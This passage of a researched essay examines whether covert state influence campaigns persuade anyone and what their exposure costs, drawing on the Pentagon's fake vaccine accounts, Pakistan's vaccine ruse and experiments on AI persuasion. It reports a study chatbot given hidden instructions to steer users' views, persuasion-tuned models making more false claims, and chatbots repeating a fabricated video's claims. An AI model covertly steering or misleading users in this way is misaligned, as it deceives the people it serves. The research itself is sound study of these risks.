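Having followers did not mean persuading them either. Among the best-connected followers of the covert Twitter accounts, the researchers counted 2,429 strong supporters of the Iranian government and 2,415 strong opponents. The supporters may have followed the accounts that posed as hardliners, while the opponents presumably already agreed with much of what the other accounts posted. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared a link to the US military. This isn't a fair comparison, since the open accounts may have been promoted more or existed longer, but it doesn't support the idea that disguise attracts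 an audience.

PRISONBREAK, the network that Fittarelli and colleagues think was most likely Israeli, had a similar record, with some exceptions. One edited video urging people to free the prisoners at Evin got 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. Videos of people supposedly chanting from balconies drew 20,000 to 60,000 views each, far above the network's usual figures, but few likes or replies. The operators posted to large X communities and may also have paid for promotion, which would explain why so many views drew so little response. The fake music video had 466 views on YouTube. The network probably reached its largest audience when news organisations ran its fabricated explosion as genuine, and X's view counts don't include that audience.

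This campaign also urged Iranians to go to the prison and free the inmates. Because that was a specific act, and they did not do it, the failure is unusually easy to see. But anyone in Tehran that day had good reasons to stay away from a building that aircraft had just bombed, so we can learn little from their absence about whether months of posts made people angrier at their government.

Money can buy reach. Entorno Diario's Spanish account got over 56 million of the more than 67 million views that the seven Pentagon-linked sites received on X. It posted 227 tweets, which averaged about 250,000 views each. Its English account posted similar material 135 times and got 2,426 views, about 18 per tweet. DiResta infers that the operators bought the Spanish audience. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so the total includes people who scrolled past and counts people again for each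 additional post they saw.

Some readers argued back. One asked in Spanish who was paying to advertise the tweet, and a Persian speaker remarked that Pishtaz News seemed "strangely promoted". Grok replied to 24 users with fact-checks of Entorno Diario. One of these users wrote four tweets disputing the site's claim that China was driving deforestation in Bolivia and concluded that livestock was the main cause. The Grok replies that DiResta read didn't mention the American funding because users had asked whether particular claims were true. But these were 24 people out of an audience of millions, and nobody knows what those who didn't respond thought of the posts, or whether they took them in at all.

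Propaganda may also work by changing what people talk about. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, interviewed Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University about their study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that planted invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. One claimed that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had previously mentioned Cartier and Zelenskyy together, so the researchers could count posts containing both words before and after the story appeared. Across the 11 stories they studied this way, each accounted on average for about 8 per cent of posts on X about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared.

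Linvill thinks this can be as powerful as changing minds, because politicians may mistake the talk for what the public believes. The figure measures conversation, however, and a post mocking the Cartier story contains the same words as one by someone who believes it. A democracy would also find it hard to copy the method honestly, since the measured success came from outrageous false stories that Russia paid influencers to spread.

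### What a conversation with AI can do

Goldstein and colleagues predicted in 2023, according to OpenAI's summary, that propagandists for hire who automated their writing might gain an advantage over their competitors. Stoic was soon trying to automate its writing. In 2024 Josh Goldstein and others published a survey experiment in which they showed Americans news articles by real foreign propagandists and articles on the same themes by GPT-3, an early model. GPT-3's articles persuaded many readers, and with some human editing they could be as persuasive as the originals.

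Later experiments tested conversation, which leaflets and news sites can't offer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, with 76,977 responses from British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, participants moved 9.4 points in the average condition. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 per cent of the original shift.

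Reading a 200-word message by the same models moved people about 7 points, and a conversation added roughly 3 more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over generic ones in two American studies, but Hackenburg and colleagues had far more participants and so were more likely to detect a difference of that size. The two teams' results were closer on personalisation, which brought no clear gain in the American studies and added less than half a point on average in the British experiments. This weakens the common fear that a state could use personal data to write each citizen an irresistible message.

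Packing the conversation with facts, or claims that sounded like facts, helped most. Instructions to use information and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But accuracy fell. When GPT-4o was told to rely on information, a second AI model with web search rated 62 per cent of its claims as accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Professional fact-checkers also rated a sample of the claims, and their scores largely agreed with that model's. Lying did not seem to be what persuaded people, since another model told to use invented information made more false claims but was no more convincing. A government would therefore gain little by ordering its chatbots to lie, but if it tuned them only for persuasion, it would probably spread more falsehoods than its officials intended.

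A sponsor does not need a leading AI company for this work either. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would be most persuasive, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidates from Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. That raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A contractor like IntelEye, which ran a downloaded model, could do the same.

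Views of presidential candidates moved less in an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the experiment had more than 2,000 participants and that about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. It describes such shifts as durable. *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, in Science News, reports that the team found movement towards the less preferred candidate in three countries. Two commentators quoted by Nature Asia (2025) pointed out that the chatbots spread inaccuracies even when instructed to be truthful.

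*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with expert human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers paid the debaters to prepare and offered them prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. The AI also increased the amount people gave to Save the Children out of a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

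The AI's advantage came from volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Volume matters more to a government than rhetorical skill, because software that equals or beats a trained persuader can do the work of thousands of them. But long, rapid replies full of claims would look odd coming from a fake student in Tehran, and a persona that writes at a believable human pace loses the advantage.

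Most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who answered had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' appeals had a detectable effect on a new donation. A 1.9-point shift is still notable so long after a single 14-minute conversation. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would build on one another or only replace what had faded.

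### Why laboratory effects shrink outside

All these participants had agreed to take part in a study, and the researchers paid them. Someone who sees a stranger's post in a social media feed has no such reason to read on. Nobody in the experiments argued the other side during the conversation, whereas real users often replied to Stoic's fake accounts by calling their comments propaganda. The researchers also asked for opinions within minutes, while the arguments were fresh.

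Another common doubt is that people behave differently when they know they are talking to a machine. Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia notes that the results might not carry over to real politics. Knowing that a message comes from an AI seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved readers' views by 9.74 points on average. Readers told that the author was an AI moved about one point less than those told it was a human, a gap small enough to be chance. Suspected bias, however, did reduce persuasion in DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026). ChatGPT argued against common misconceptions about economics and persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased.

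*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the best test of whether laboratory findings on AI persuasion hold in ordinary life. The researchers built a chatbot service resembling ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group kept the normal assistant for eight weeks. Another got an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The third kept the normal assistant and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans hold firm views on it and because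 it can come up in any talk about jobs or money.

| | Hidden persuasion over eight weeks | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical number of words about basic income | 54 in each conversation that mentioned it | 212 |
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations (a unit based on how widely answers vary) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
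| Uncertainty around that change | From −1.6 to 3.7 points | From 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The one-point change is indistinguishable from zero, though the broader three-question measure showed a small effect. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no clear change.

The difference arose partly because many people with the steered assistant never met an argument about basic income. After five weeks only a third had, so the researchers began suggesting economic topics and adding economic news, but 40 per cent still never did. People rarely discuss politics with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections or voting featured in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

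But the argument, made in passing, also had little effect on people who encountered it. The researchers estimated that effect at 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings encountered more than twice as many arguments, but their views shifted no more. Timing seems to matter too, because the effect was about 0.1 standard deviations among people whose conversations gave the assistant an opening to raise the subject within a day of the final survey. People were not randomly assigned to this timing, but the result suggests that the open conversation had a larger effect partly because the researchers measured it immediately.

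Users also rated the steered assistant as somewhat more biased and more eager to persuade, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. If the company had pushed harder, it would probably have driven more of them away.

This experiment differs from a state campaign in several ways. The chatbot hid that it was trying to persuade, whereas a fake persona may argue openly and hide who it works for. Governments do not usually control the assistant on a foreigner's phone. A persona can talk politics all day, but its target has not spent four weeks talking to it and can easily ignore it. The participants knew they were in a study, and the researchers paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week, so the chatbot had more chances to persuade them than it would have with most users. On the other hand, the chatbot's instructions were restrained, and a sponsor could train a model specifically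 to persuade. Velez and colleagues note that an effect this small could still matter in a close election.

### Where persuasion did work

Trusted people can shift views in ordinary life. For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election and encouraged some to follow five creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December. Some creators posted mainly about politics, from a progressive point of view. Others made videos on subjects such as food, fashion or humour and only occasionally touched on public policy, partly through a fellowship programme that supported policy videos. Comparison groups followed creators with no political content, received summaries by text and email, or got nothing.

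The creators shifted participants' policy views and political outlook by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, several times the effect of the hidden chatbot. Participants also gave about 10 percentage points more of their donations to liberal causes, and these differences were still present in January. Followers of the political creators were several percentage points more likely to report voting for Harris. Neither kind of creator made people more likely to vote or protest. Creators who seldom mentioned politics probably had more effect per political video, and participants rated them as more trustworthy.

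The researchers still had to pay for participants' attention. The clear effects came from participants who could earn $20 for each of nine quizzes on the creators' non-political videos, and who watched 11 to 15 videos by each creator. But participants watched on their own phones, in feeds full of competing content during a presidential campaign, so the study is much closer to real life than a single survey.

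The creators were real people, and their influence seems to have depended on trust they had built over time, which a new fake persona lacks. A government can make use of that trust by secretly paying a real creator, as the Pentagon did with sympathetic local voices before 2010. It can also pay openly, but nobody has measured how much of the effect would survive. Secret payment puts the creator's reputation at risk, because followers would feel cheated if they found out.

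### More posts, little proof of influence

AI has clearly increased production. In *Cheap Tricks*, the Graphika researchers Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) report that the influence campaigns they examined had become faster and larger with AI, rather than more sophisticated as experts had expected. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, followed a propaganda site with ties to Russia as it adopted AI. Its output rose, and in a survey experiment its articles were about as persuasive as before. Propagandists gain because articles of the same quality cost less to produce, but this isn't evidence that each reader is easier to persuade.

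Agents have not changed this so far. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), which revealed IntelEye's accounts, describes the agent-run campaigns as crude. IntelEye's co-founder said much the same of his own agents, though he had an interest in making them sound harmless. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) tested a much simpler method. On Reddit, apparently human and openly automated accounts gave users symbolic awards that praised their logic, sensitivity or integrity, or said they had won a lottery. The researchers concluded that users may be fairly resistant to simple manipulation of this kind, though not necessarily to bots that imitate human conversation. The experiment measured behaviour on the site and did not try to change anyone's politics.

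In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) argues that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains an open question whether they influence public opinion. Some of her examples are closer to office work than persuasion. Iranian propagandists used Claude to draft doctrine and plan the Supreme Leader's funeral, and a former editor of Sputnik Moldova used it to produce articles.

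The evidence supports her on output. On influence, it supports her only in that proof is missing, because almost nobody has measured changes in opinion against a comparison group. The sceptics' best evidence comes from campaigns that were badly run or used early agents, and models keep improving. The Hackenburg experiments also show that AI can change people's minds once they talk to it. An agent that could hold thousands of willing conversations at once could therefore persuade more people than one that posts slogans, but that depends on how many foreigners would choose to spend 14 minutes discussing China with a stranger.

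Influence campaigns can also reach people through the chatbots they already use. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video linked to Russia accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Jessica Brandt, who opposes covert persuasion by democracies, reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026) that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims. The danger is that chatbots lend a fabrication their credibility, as news organisations did with the Evin Prison video. Someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate has also chosen the subject and is paying attention, unlike most people who see propaganda. No one has measured how many voters received the false answers or whether the answers changed any votes.

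### A study that could settle it

Researchers would have to send the same message with and without its real sponsor's name to learn whether secrecy makes it more persuasive. None of the AI experiments described here put a government's name on a message, so they don't show whether a post from a fake Iranian student persuades more people than one signed by the US government.

A good design would combine the natural feeds of the creator study with the random hidden treatment of the chatbot study. Researchers would recruit people in a country that such campaigns target and randomly divide them into four groups. The first would see nothing from the campaign, the second would see truthful posts signed by a foreign government, and the third would see the same posts from an invented local person. The fourth would see what the third saw and could also talk to the invented person, with an AI agent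 writing the replies. Everyone would still see rival messages, and nobody would earn money for paying attention. The researchers would record how many people saw the posts, how many responded, and what every participant thought one month and six months later, including those who ignored the posts.

Such a study would need to be large. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in their final comparison, and their estimate of one percentage point was not clearly different from zero. Detecting a true one-point change on that question four times out of five would take about 37,000 people, roughly 14 times as many.

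Consent is a harder problem. Participants who know that some accounts may be fake will be warier than the people whom real campaigns target, but running the experiment without telling them would itself be a covert influence campaign against civilians. The nearest acceptable compromise is to tell people in advance that, as part of a study, their feeds will contain some political posts with undisclosed sponsors, and to reveal everything afterwards. The results would probably understate what a secret campaign could do, but comparing signed and disguised posts would still be informative.

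A government that advertises openly could answer part of the question without deceiving anyone, by leaving randomly chosen towns out of a campaign and then surveying people in both sets of towns. The comparison would show whether buying tens of millions of views changes any opinions, though not what a fake persona adds. Congress could ask for the result before the Pentagon next renews a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

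## What exposure costs a democracy

The best measurement of the damage done by exposing a secret operation comes from spying, not persuasion. In the summer of 2010 the CIA came to suspect that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, and it wanted proof before sending soldiers into Pakistan. It recruited a local doctor, Shakil Afridi, to vaccinate children in the city against hepatitis B. The CIA hoped to get DNA from the children in the compound and compare it with that of bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston. The health workers Afridi hired did not know about the plan. They began in a poor neighbourhood in March 2011 and then moved to the rich suburb where the compound stood. It is still unclear whether they got a sample. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and on 11 July The Guardian revealed the ruse.

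The Pakistani Taliban had long told parents that polio drops were a foreign plot to sterilise Muslims. Afridi's case gave them a true story to add to the false ones. A Taliban religious ruling of June 2012 warned that polio workers "could also be spies" and cited him as proof.

### How two economists measured the damage

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups changed. Comparing vaccination rates before and after July 2011 would prove little on its own, because a flood, a budget cut or a new health programme could have changed the rates in the same months.

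1. They sorted children by date of birth. Most Pakistani children who get a first dose of polio vaccine get it within about three months, so the parents of a child born in January 2011 had usually decided before The Guardian's story. The parents of a child born that August decided after it. The researchers left out children born from March to June 2011, whose parents were deciding as the news broke.
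2. They sorted districts by politics, using the 2008 vote for a coalition of Islamist parties with close ties to the Taliban. It won only 3 per cent nationally but more than 20 per cent in some districts. Parents there were more likely to hear the Taliban's warnings and to believe them.
3. They compared earlier and later children within each district, then compared those changes between districts with strong and weak Islamist support. A change that affected the whole country equally cancels out, and so does anything permanent about a district, such as bad roads.
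4. They checked that strong and weak districts had been moving in step before the news. Among the children born earlier, the gap between the districts fluctuated around zero with no trend.

In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

vaccinated = β × (born after July 2011 × Islamist support) + district + month of birth + age + everything else

"Vaccinated" is 1 if a child is vaccinated and 0 if not. β is the extra change in a child's chance of vaccination for each standard deviation of Islamist support in the district. The data came from a household survey covering 18,795 children under two. A dose counted only if the interviewer saw it on the child's vaccination card, because parents often misremember.

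| First dose | Children with the dose on their card | Fall per standard deviation of Islamist support | Fall as a share of the usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42% | 5.8 points | 14% |
| Diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | 45% | 5.4 points | 12% |
| Measles | 28% | 5.4 points | 19% |
| All three | 25% | 5.7 points | 23% |

In the published version (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann 2022, *Journal of the European Economic Association*), vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 per cent in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, relative to districts at the 10th. The 2021 working paper gives the same range. These falls are larger than those in the table because the two kinds of district differ in Islamist support by more than one standard deviation, the difference used in the table. All these percentages are shares of the usual vaccination rate, not percentage points.

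These figures do not measure the national fall, because any loss of trust in vaccinators shared across Pakistan cancels out in step 3. The full damage may therefore have been greater.

The fall seems to have come from parents' choices rather than a shortage of vaccinators. The number of vaccination drives changed no more in Islamist districts than elsewhere. Parents there also became less likely to take a sick child to a doctor and more likely to turn to spiritualists, homeopaths and other informal healers. Rates for the polio and combined diphtheria vaccines fell about three points further among girls than among boys, which fits the rumour that the vaccine was meant to sterilise girls in particular.

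Polio cases rose as well. Each standard deviation increase in Islamist support was associated with about 0.8 more cases per district per year, nearly doubling the average. This result is weaker than the one on vaccination because it relies on annual counts for only four years (2009, 2010, 2011 and 2014). Gunmen also began killing vaccination workers in July 2012, so some of the rise in 2014 may have come from violence instead of distrust. But only about one infected child in 200 shows visible symptoms, so even a few extra cases mean the virus was spreading widely.

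The Taliban's propaganda seems to have caused much of the fall in vaccination. Pakistan's main newspapers and television channels covered the ruse thoroughly and generally supported vaccination. Vaccination fell most where people ignored or distrusted these outlets and got their news from religious leaders, relatives and gatherings, so the news alone probably did not cause the fall. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann treat this pattern as suggestive, because the survey of news habits dates from 2013, after the events.

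The damage also faded fairly quickly, though not in time to help any child who had already caught polio. Children born after mid-2012 showed a smaller gap, possibly because vaccinators had started bringing in religious leaders and carrying religious rulings that approved the vaccine.

### A promise about vaccination programmes

In January 2013 the deans of twelve American schools of public health wrote to President Barack Obama, a month after gunmen in Karachi killed several polio workers, including a teenage girl. According to Newswise, they asked him to promise that the United States would not again use a vaccination campaign as cover for spying, and recalled that the Peace Corps' first director had got President Kennedy to pledge not to infiltrate the Peace Corps.

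The CIA's director, John Brennan, adopted such a policy in August 2013. Under it, the CIA would make no operational use of vaccination programmes or their workers anywhere in the world, and would not seek or exploit genetic material collected through them. The White House told the deans about the policy in a letter of 16 May 2014. Because the public had not known of it for those nine months, it could not have reassured anyone during that time.

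In a May 2014 email, since released, a CIA spokesperson said that militants in Pakistan had been attacking aid workers for years before the raid on bin Laden. That may well be right, and it is a good reason not to blame the ruse for every murder of a vaccinator. But it doesn't rebut the economists' finding that parents' choices changed after July 2011.

The promise binds one agency and addresses only what had gone wrong, the use of vaccination programmes as cover. It does not restrict what American agencies may tell foreigners about vaccines, so the Pentagon's fake accounts did not break it when they began attacking Chinese vaccines six years later.

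### Low vaccination in the Philippines

By June 2021, only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated against Covid, against a government target of 70 million, and almost 24,000 people had died of Covid. China Daily (2024) took these figures from the Reuters investigation and repeated Reuters' finding that the difficulty of vaccinating people contributed to the worst death rate in the region.

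There is no good way to tell how much the Pentagon's campaign contributed to these numbers. The dengue-vaccine scare had already made many Filipinos wary, and doses were scarce. When a country has fewer doses than willing people, a dose that one person refuses goes to someone else. Refusals then barely change the number of people vaccinated until supply catches up with demand, though those who refuse are still at risk. Joel Schectman, one of the Reuters reporters, told Democracy Now! that the campaign's impact was impossible to measure. He still called distrust of the vaccine "incredibly harmful", since Sinovac's was the only one available at the time.

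Whatever the posts did to vaccination in 2021 was direct harm, not blowback, because nobody in Manila knew about the American accounts until 2024.

Exposure in the Philippines may even have the opposite effect on trust in vaccines from exposure in Pakistan, where it made vaccinators look like spies. In the Philippines it made the rumours about a vaccine look like a foreign military's invention, so Filipinos who learned this might trust vaccines a little more. Exposure should also reduce trust in the United States, and possibly in anything a stranger writes in Tagalog. Pollsters have measured only the effect on trust in the United States.

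### Filipino trust in the United States

Social Weather Stations (SWS), a Philippine polling institute, regularly asks adults how much they trust various countries. Its net rating is the percentage with much trust minus the percentage with little. The figures below come from Rappler, Inquirer's *Our trust in other countries*, Manila Bulletin's *United States gets 'very good' trust rating* (2025) and GMA News' *SWS*.

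| Survey | Net trust in the United States | Net trust in China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | +67 | −27 |
| July 2020 (by phone) | +42 | −36 |
| December 2024 | +61 | −30 |
| April 2025 | +58 | −30 |
| June 2025 | +63 | −20 |
| June 2026 | +42 | −16 |

Reuters published its story in June 2024. Six months later, Filipinos' net trust in the United States was +61, and a year later it was +63, when 72 per cent had much trust and 9 per cent had little. Scientific American's charge that the campaign tarnished American credibility may be true among health officials or diplomats, but these figures show little sign of lasting damage among the general public.

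Other pollsters asked different questions, so their results aren't directly comparable with these, but they point in the same direction. In June 2022 Pulse Asia found that 89 per cent of Filipinos trusted the United States (Manila Bulletin, 2022). In February 2024, four months before the exposé, 75 per cent had "great trust" in it, according to Mateo's *Poll* (2024). Asia News Network's *Survey* reports that in December 2025, 82 per cent wanted their government to work with the United States in the disputed waters of the West Philippine Sea, and 11 per cent wanted it to work with China.

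Filipinos' net trust in the United States then fell 21 points, to +42 in June 2026, though a majority still had much trust, according to *US, Japan retain 'good' net trust ratings* (Mateo, 2026). A comparison of the Philippines with its neighbours, similar to the one in the Pakistan study, suggests that the drop is unlikely to be a delayed reaction to the exposé two years earlier. Pew Research Center's *Most People in 35 Countries Say China Has a Large Impact* (2024) found that 74 per cent of Filipinos had a favourable view of the United States. Its interviews ended on 21 May 2024, just before the Reuters story. By spring 2026 the figure was 56 per cent, according to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026).

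That is a fall of 18 points. But the Philippines moved with the region: the ten other countries in Asia and the Pacific that Pew polled in both years fell by an average of 21 points, ranging from 6 in India to 41 in Thailand. Opinion of the United States dropped 20 points in Japan, which the vaccine campaign is not known to have reached. WNYC's *China and Xi favored over U.S. and Trump in many nations* notes that Pew's 2026 interviews overlapped with the start of the American and Israeli war on Iran. This comparison is cruder than Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann's, since the other countries had their own disputes with Washington. It could miss a small additional loss in the Philippines, though probably not a large one.

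The SWS question is also imprecise, because it names a country and leaves people to decide what they are trusting. Mahar Mangahas, who founded SWS, guesses in the Inquirer that most think first of how that country treats Filipino workers. Single events can still move the rating. Singapore's rating went negative in 1995 after the country executed Flor Contemplacion, a Filipina domestic worker, and later recovered. The American rating also fell 25 points between December 2019 and July 2020, when hardly anyone outside the military knew that a vaccine campaign existed, although SWS conducted the July survey by mobile phone. Swings that large could easily hide the effect of a newspaper investigation.

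The July 2020 figures show that Filipinos trusted the United States far more than China in the same month that one of the campaign's fake Filipino accounts posted about the syringe and the Chinese flag. The Pentagon was therefore hiding American involvement from an audience that mostly liked the United States.

### Labels and denials

In an experiment published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* (2020), Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross showed people election misinformation from RT, the Russian state broadcaster. A label shown with the message that identified RT's connection to the Russian state could reduce the misinformation's effect, but only when the label was too prominent to miss. That fits what DiResta found on X, where readers guessed the wrong government when the funding notice was on an "About" page.

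Real exposures rarely come so early. Filipinos learned who was behind the vaccine posts four years after the first one appeared. In the largest chatbot experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who had talked to GPT-4o kept less than half of their change of opinion a month later, so by the time a journalist names the sponsor, there may be little persuasion left to undo. Late exposure can punish the sponsor, but it does very little for the people the campaign deceived, and it can't reverse someone's decision to skip a vaccination in 2021.

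The RT result may not apply to every democracy, either. Being named should hurt a sponsor most where the audience dislikes it. In the same Pew survey, from spring 2026, only 15 per cent of Pakistanis viewed the United States favourably, compared with 56 per cent of Filipinos. Officials have the strongest reason to hide their role where discovery would confirm what people already suspect.

A democracy caught running a covert influence campaign may face only mild consequences from other governments, even if its denial is absurd. *Denying the Obvious*, a 2024 article in *International Organization*, starts from Russia's 2014 denial that its forces were helping separatists in eastern Ukraine. It reports experimental evidence that even an implausible denial lowered people's wish to escalate.

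The finding concerns hostile acts and the desire for revenge, which is only one of the possible harms. It doesn't show whether people who heard the denial believed what that government told them next. Still, relations between Washington and Manila fit the idea that allied governments forgive quickly. On 30 July 2024, about six weeks after the Reuters story, the American secretaries of state and defence visited Manila and announced $500 million in military aid. But the Philippines was facing Chinese ships at sea, so it had strong reasons to overlook an insult.

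### What rivals do with the news

China's foreign ministry told Reuters that it had long maintained that the American government manipulated social media and spread misinformation. The ministry's own government had spread an unproven story about the origin of Covid, but now a Western news agency had documented a case of American manipulation and a Pentagon official had acknowledged it. The Chinese state-controlled newspaper China Daily ran its account within days. Its passages on vaccination could rely on Reuters' figures and the shock of Filipino health professionals without inventing anything.

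Exposure gave Chinese media a true and damaging story about the United States, but there is no sign that it won over Filipinos. SWS recorded its lowest ever net trust in China, −54, that same month. On 17 June, the day of China Daily's article, Chinese coast guards armed with knives and axes confronted a Philippine navy supply mission at Second Thomas Shoal, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. That confrontation mattered more to Filipinos than the story about the Americans.

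The Taliban made far better use of the Abbottabad ruse. Their audience already trusted them and had little other news, and they already had a rumour about vaccines that the ruse seemed to confirm. China had neither advantage in the Philippines. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that the damage from exposure depends heavily on who picks up the story and whether people in the target country already listen to them. Planners could often find that out beforehand. The CIA, for example, could have known at the time that the Taliban were telling Pakistanis that vaccinators served the West.

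Exposure has harmed people who had no part in the campaign, such as the Iranian protesters whose chants became easier to dismiss as foreign work.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a government values a secret campaign at $10 million if all goes well. There is some probability that the campaign becomes public, and exposure then carries a cost, which the government has somehow put into dollars. All these numbers are made up. The expected result is

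benefit − (probability of exposure × cost of exposure)

and the campaign breaks even when the probability of exposure equals the benefit divided by the cost. The formula is generous to the campaign, because it lets the sponsor keep the full benefit even after exposure.

| Cost if exposed | 10% chance of exposure | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | +$9.5 million | +$7.5 million | +$5.5 million |
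| $40 million | +$6 million | −$10 million | −$26 million |
| $400 million | −$30 million | −$190 million | −$350 million |

In the top row, the campaign is worth running at any probability of exposure, because the cost of exposure is less than the benefit. In the bottom row, the sponsor would have to keep the probability below 2.5 per cent, which is hard to believe of a campaign that uses contractors and hundreds of accounts on platforms that other companies own. The probability of exposure affects the decision only in the middle row, where the break-even point is 25 per cent.

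So the cost of exposure decides most cases, and it is the figure officials know least about. The probability of exposure cannot exceed 100 per cent, but the cost could be close to nothing, as the Philippine polls would suggest, or could include children paralysed by polio. The benefit matters too. Measured effects on opinion outside the laboratory are mostly small, and if the campaign were worth $1 million instead of $10 million, even the top row would be negative at a 50 per cent chance of exposure.

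Much also depends on whose costs are counted. If exposure costs the agency $5 million in embarrassment and costs other people $395 million, in illness or in lost trust between neighbours, then at a 90 per cent chance of exposure the agency still expects a gain of $5.5 million, while the expected loss for everyone together is $350 million. This can happen without bad intent if the agency's staff count only the costs that fall on the agency.

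The calculation should also include direct harm, without multiplying it by the probability of exposure. If the messages do $15 million of damage to the people who believe them, a campaign worth $10 million is a loss even if it stays secret. For posts that tell people to avoid the main available vaccine in a pandemic, direct harm alone would probably make the campaign a loss.

Governments rarely run just one campaign. If each has a 10 per cent chance of exposure, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten independent campaigns will be exposed, casting doubt on the others and on honest messages. The Katzenbach committee had the same worry about private American groups in 1967.

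### Missing measurements

The trust questions in the Philippine polls do not mention the vaccine campaign, so they don't show how many Filipinos have heard of it. If few have, ratings held steady in 2024 and 2025 more because people didn't know about the campaign than because they forgave it, and trust could still fall if a film, an election or a quarrel with Washington brings the story back.

SWS could cheaply test how learning about the campaign affects trust, without the deception that an experiment with fake personas involves. It could tell a random half of its usual 1,200 respondents what Reuters found and the Pentagon admitted, then ask everyone how much they trust the United States, the health department and vaccines. A sample of that size would usually be large enough to detect a difference of about eight points between the halves.

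None of these cases directly tests Brandt's fear, either, that citizens who learn of their government's deceptions abroad will stop believing it at home. Nor has anyone measured whether people who discover one fake account then dismiss true warnings, such as a health alert or a report of Russian trolls. Some costs will never appear in a survey, such as whether officials in Manila now share less with their American counterparts, which only those officials know.

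## Can secret campaigns be kept under control?

A military command or spy agency that runs a secret campaign suffers few of the consequences when things go wrong, so somebody outside it has to know about the campaign and be able to stop it. American law gives this job to the president, the defence secretary and certain committees of Congress. The campaign against Chinese vaccines shows how these checks worked in practice.

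### Two sets of American rules

The main law on secret action abroad, the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, requires the president to sign a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president may decide first and produce the written finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve something that has already happened, and it must name every agency that will take a significant part. The president normally sends it to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action starts, but in extraordinary circumstances may restrict it to eight leaders of Congress.

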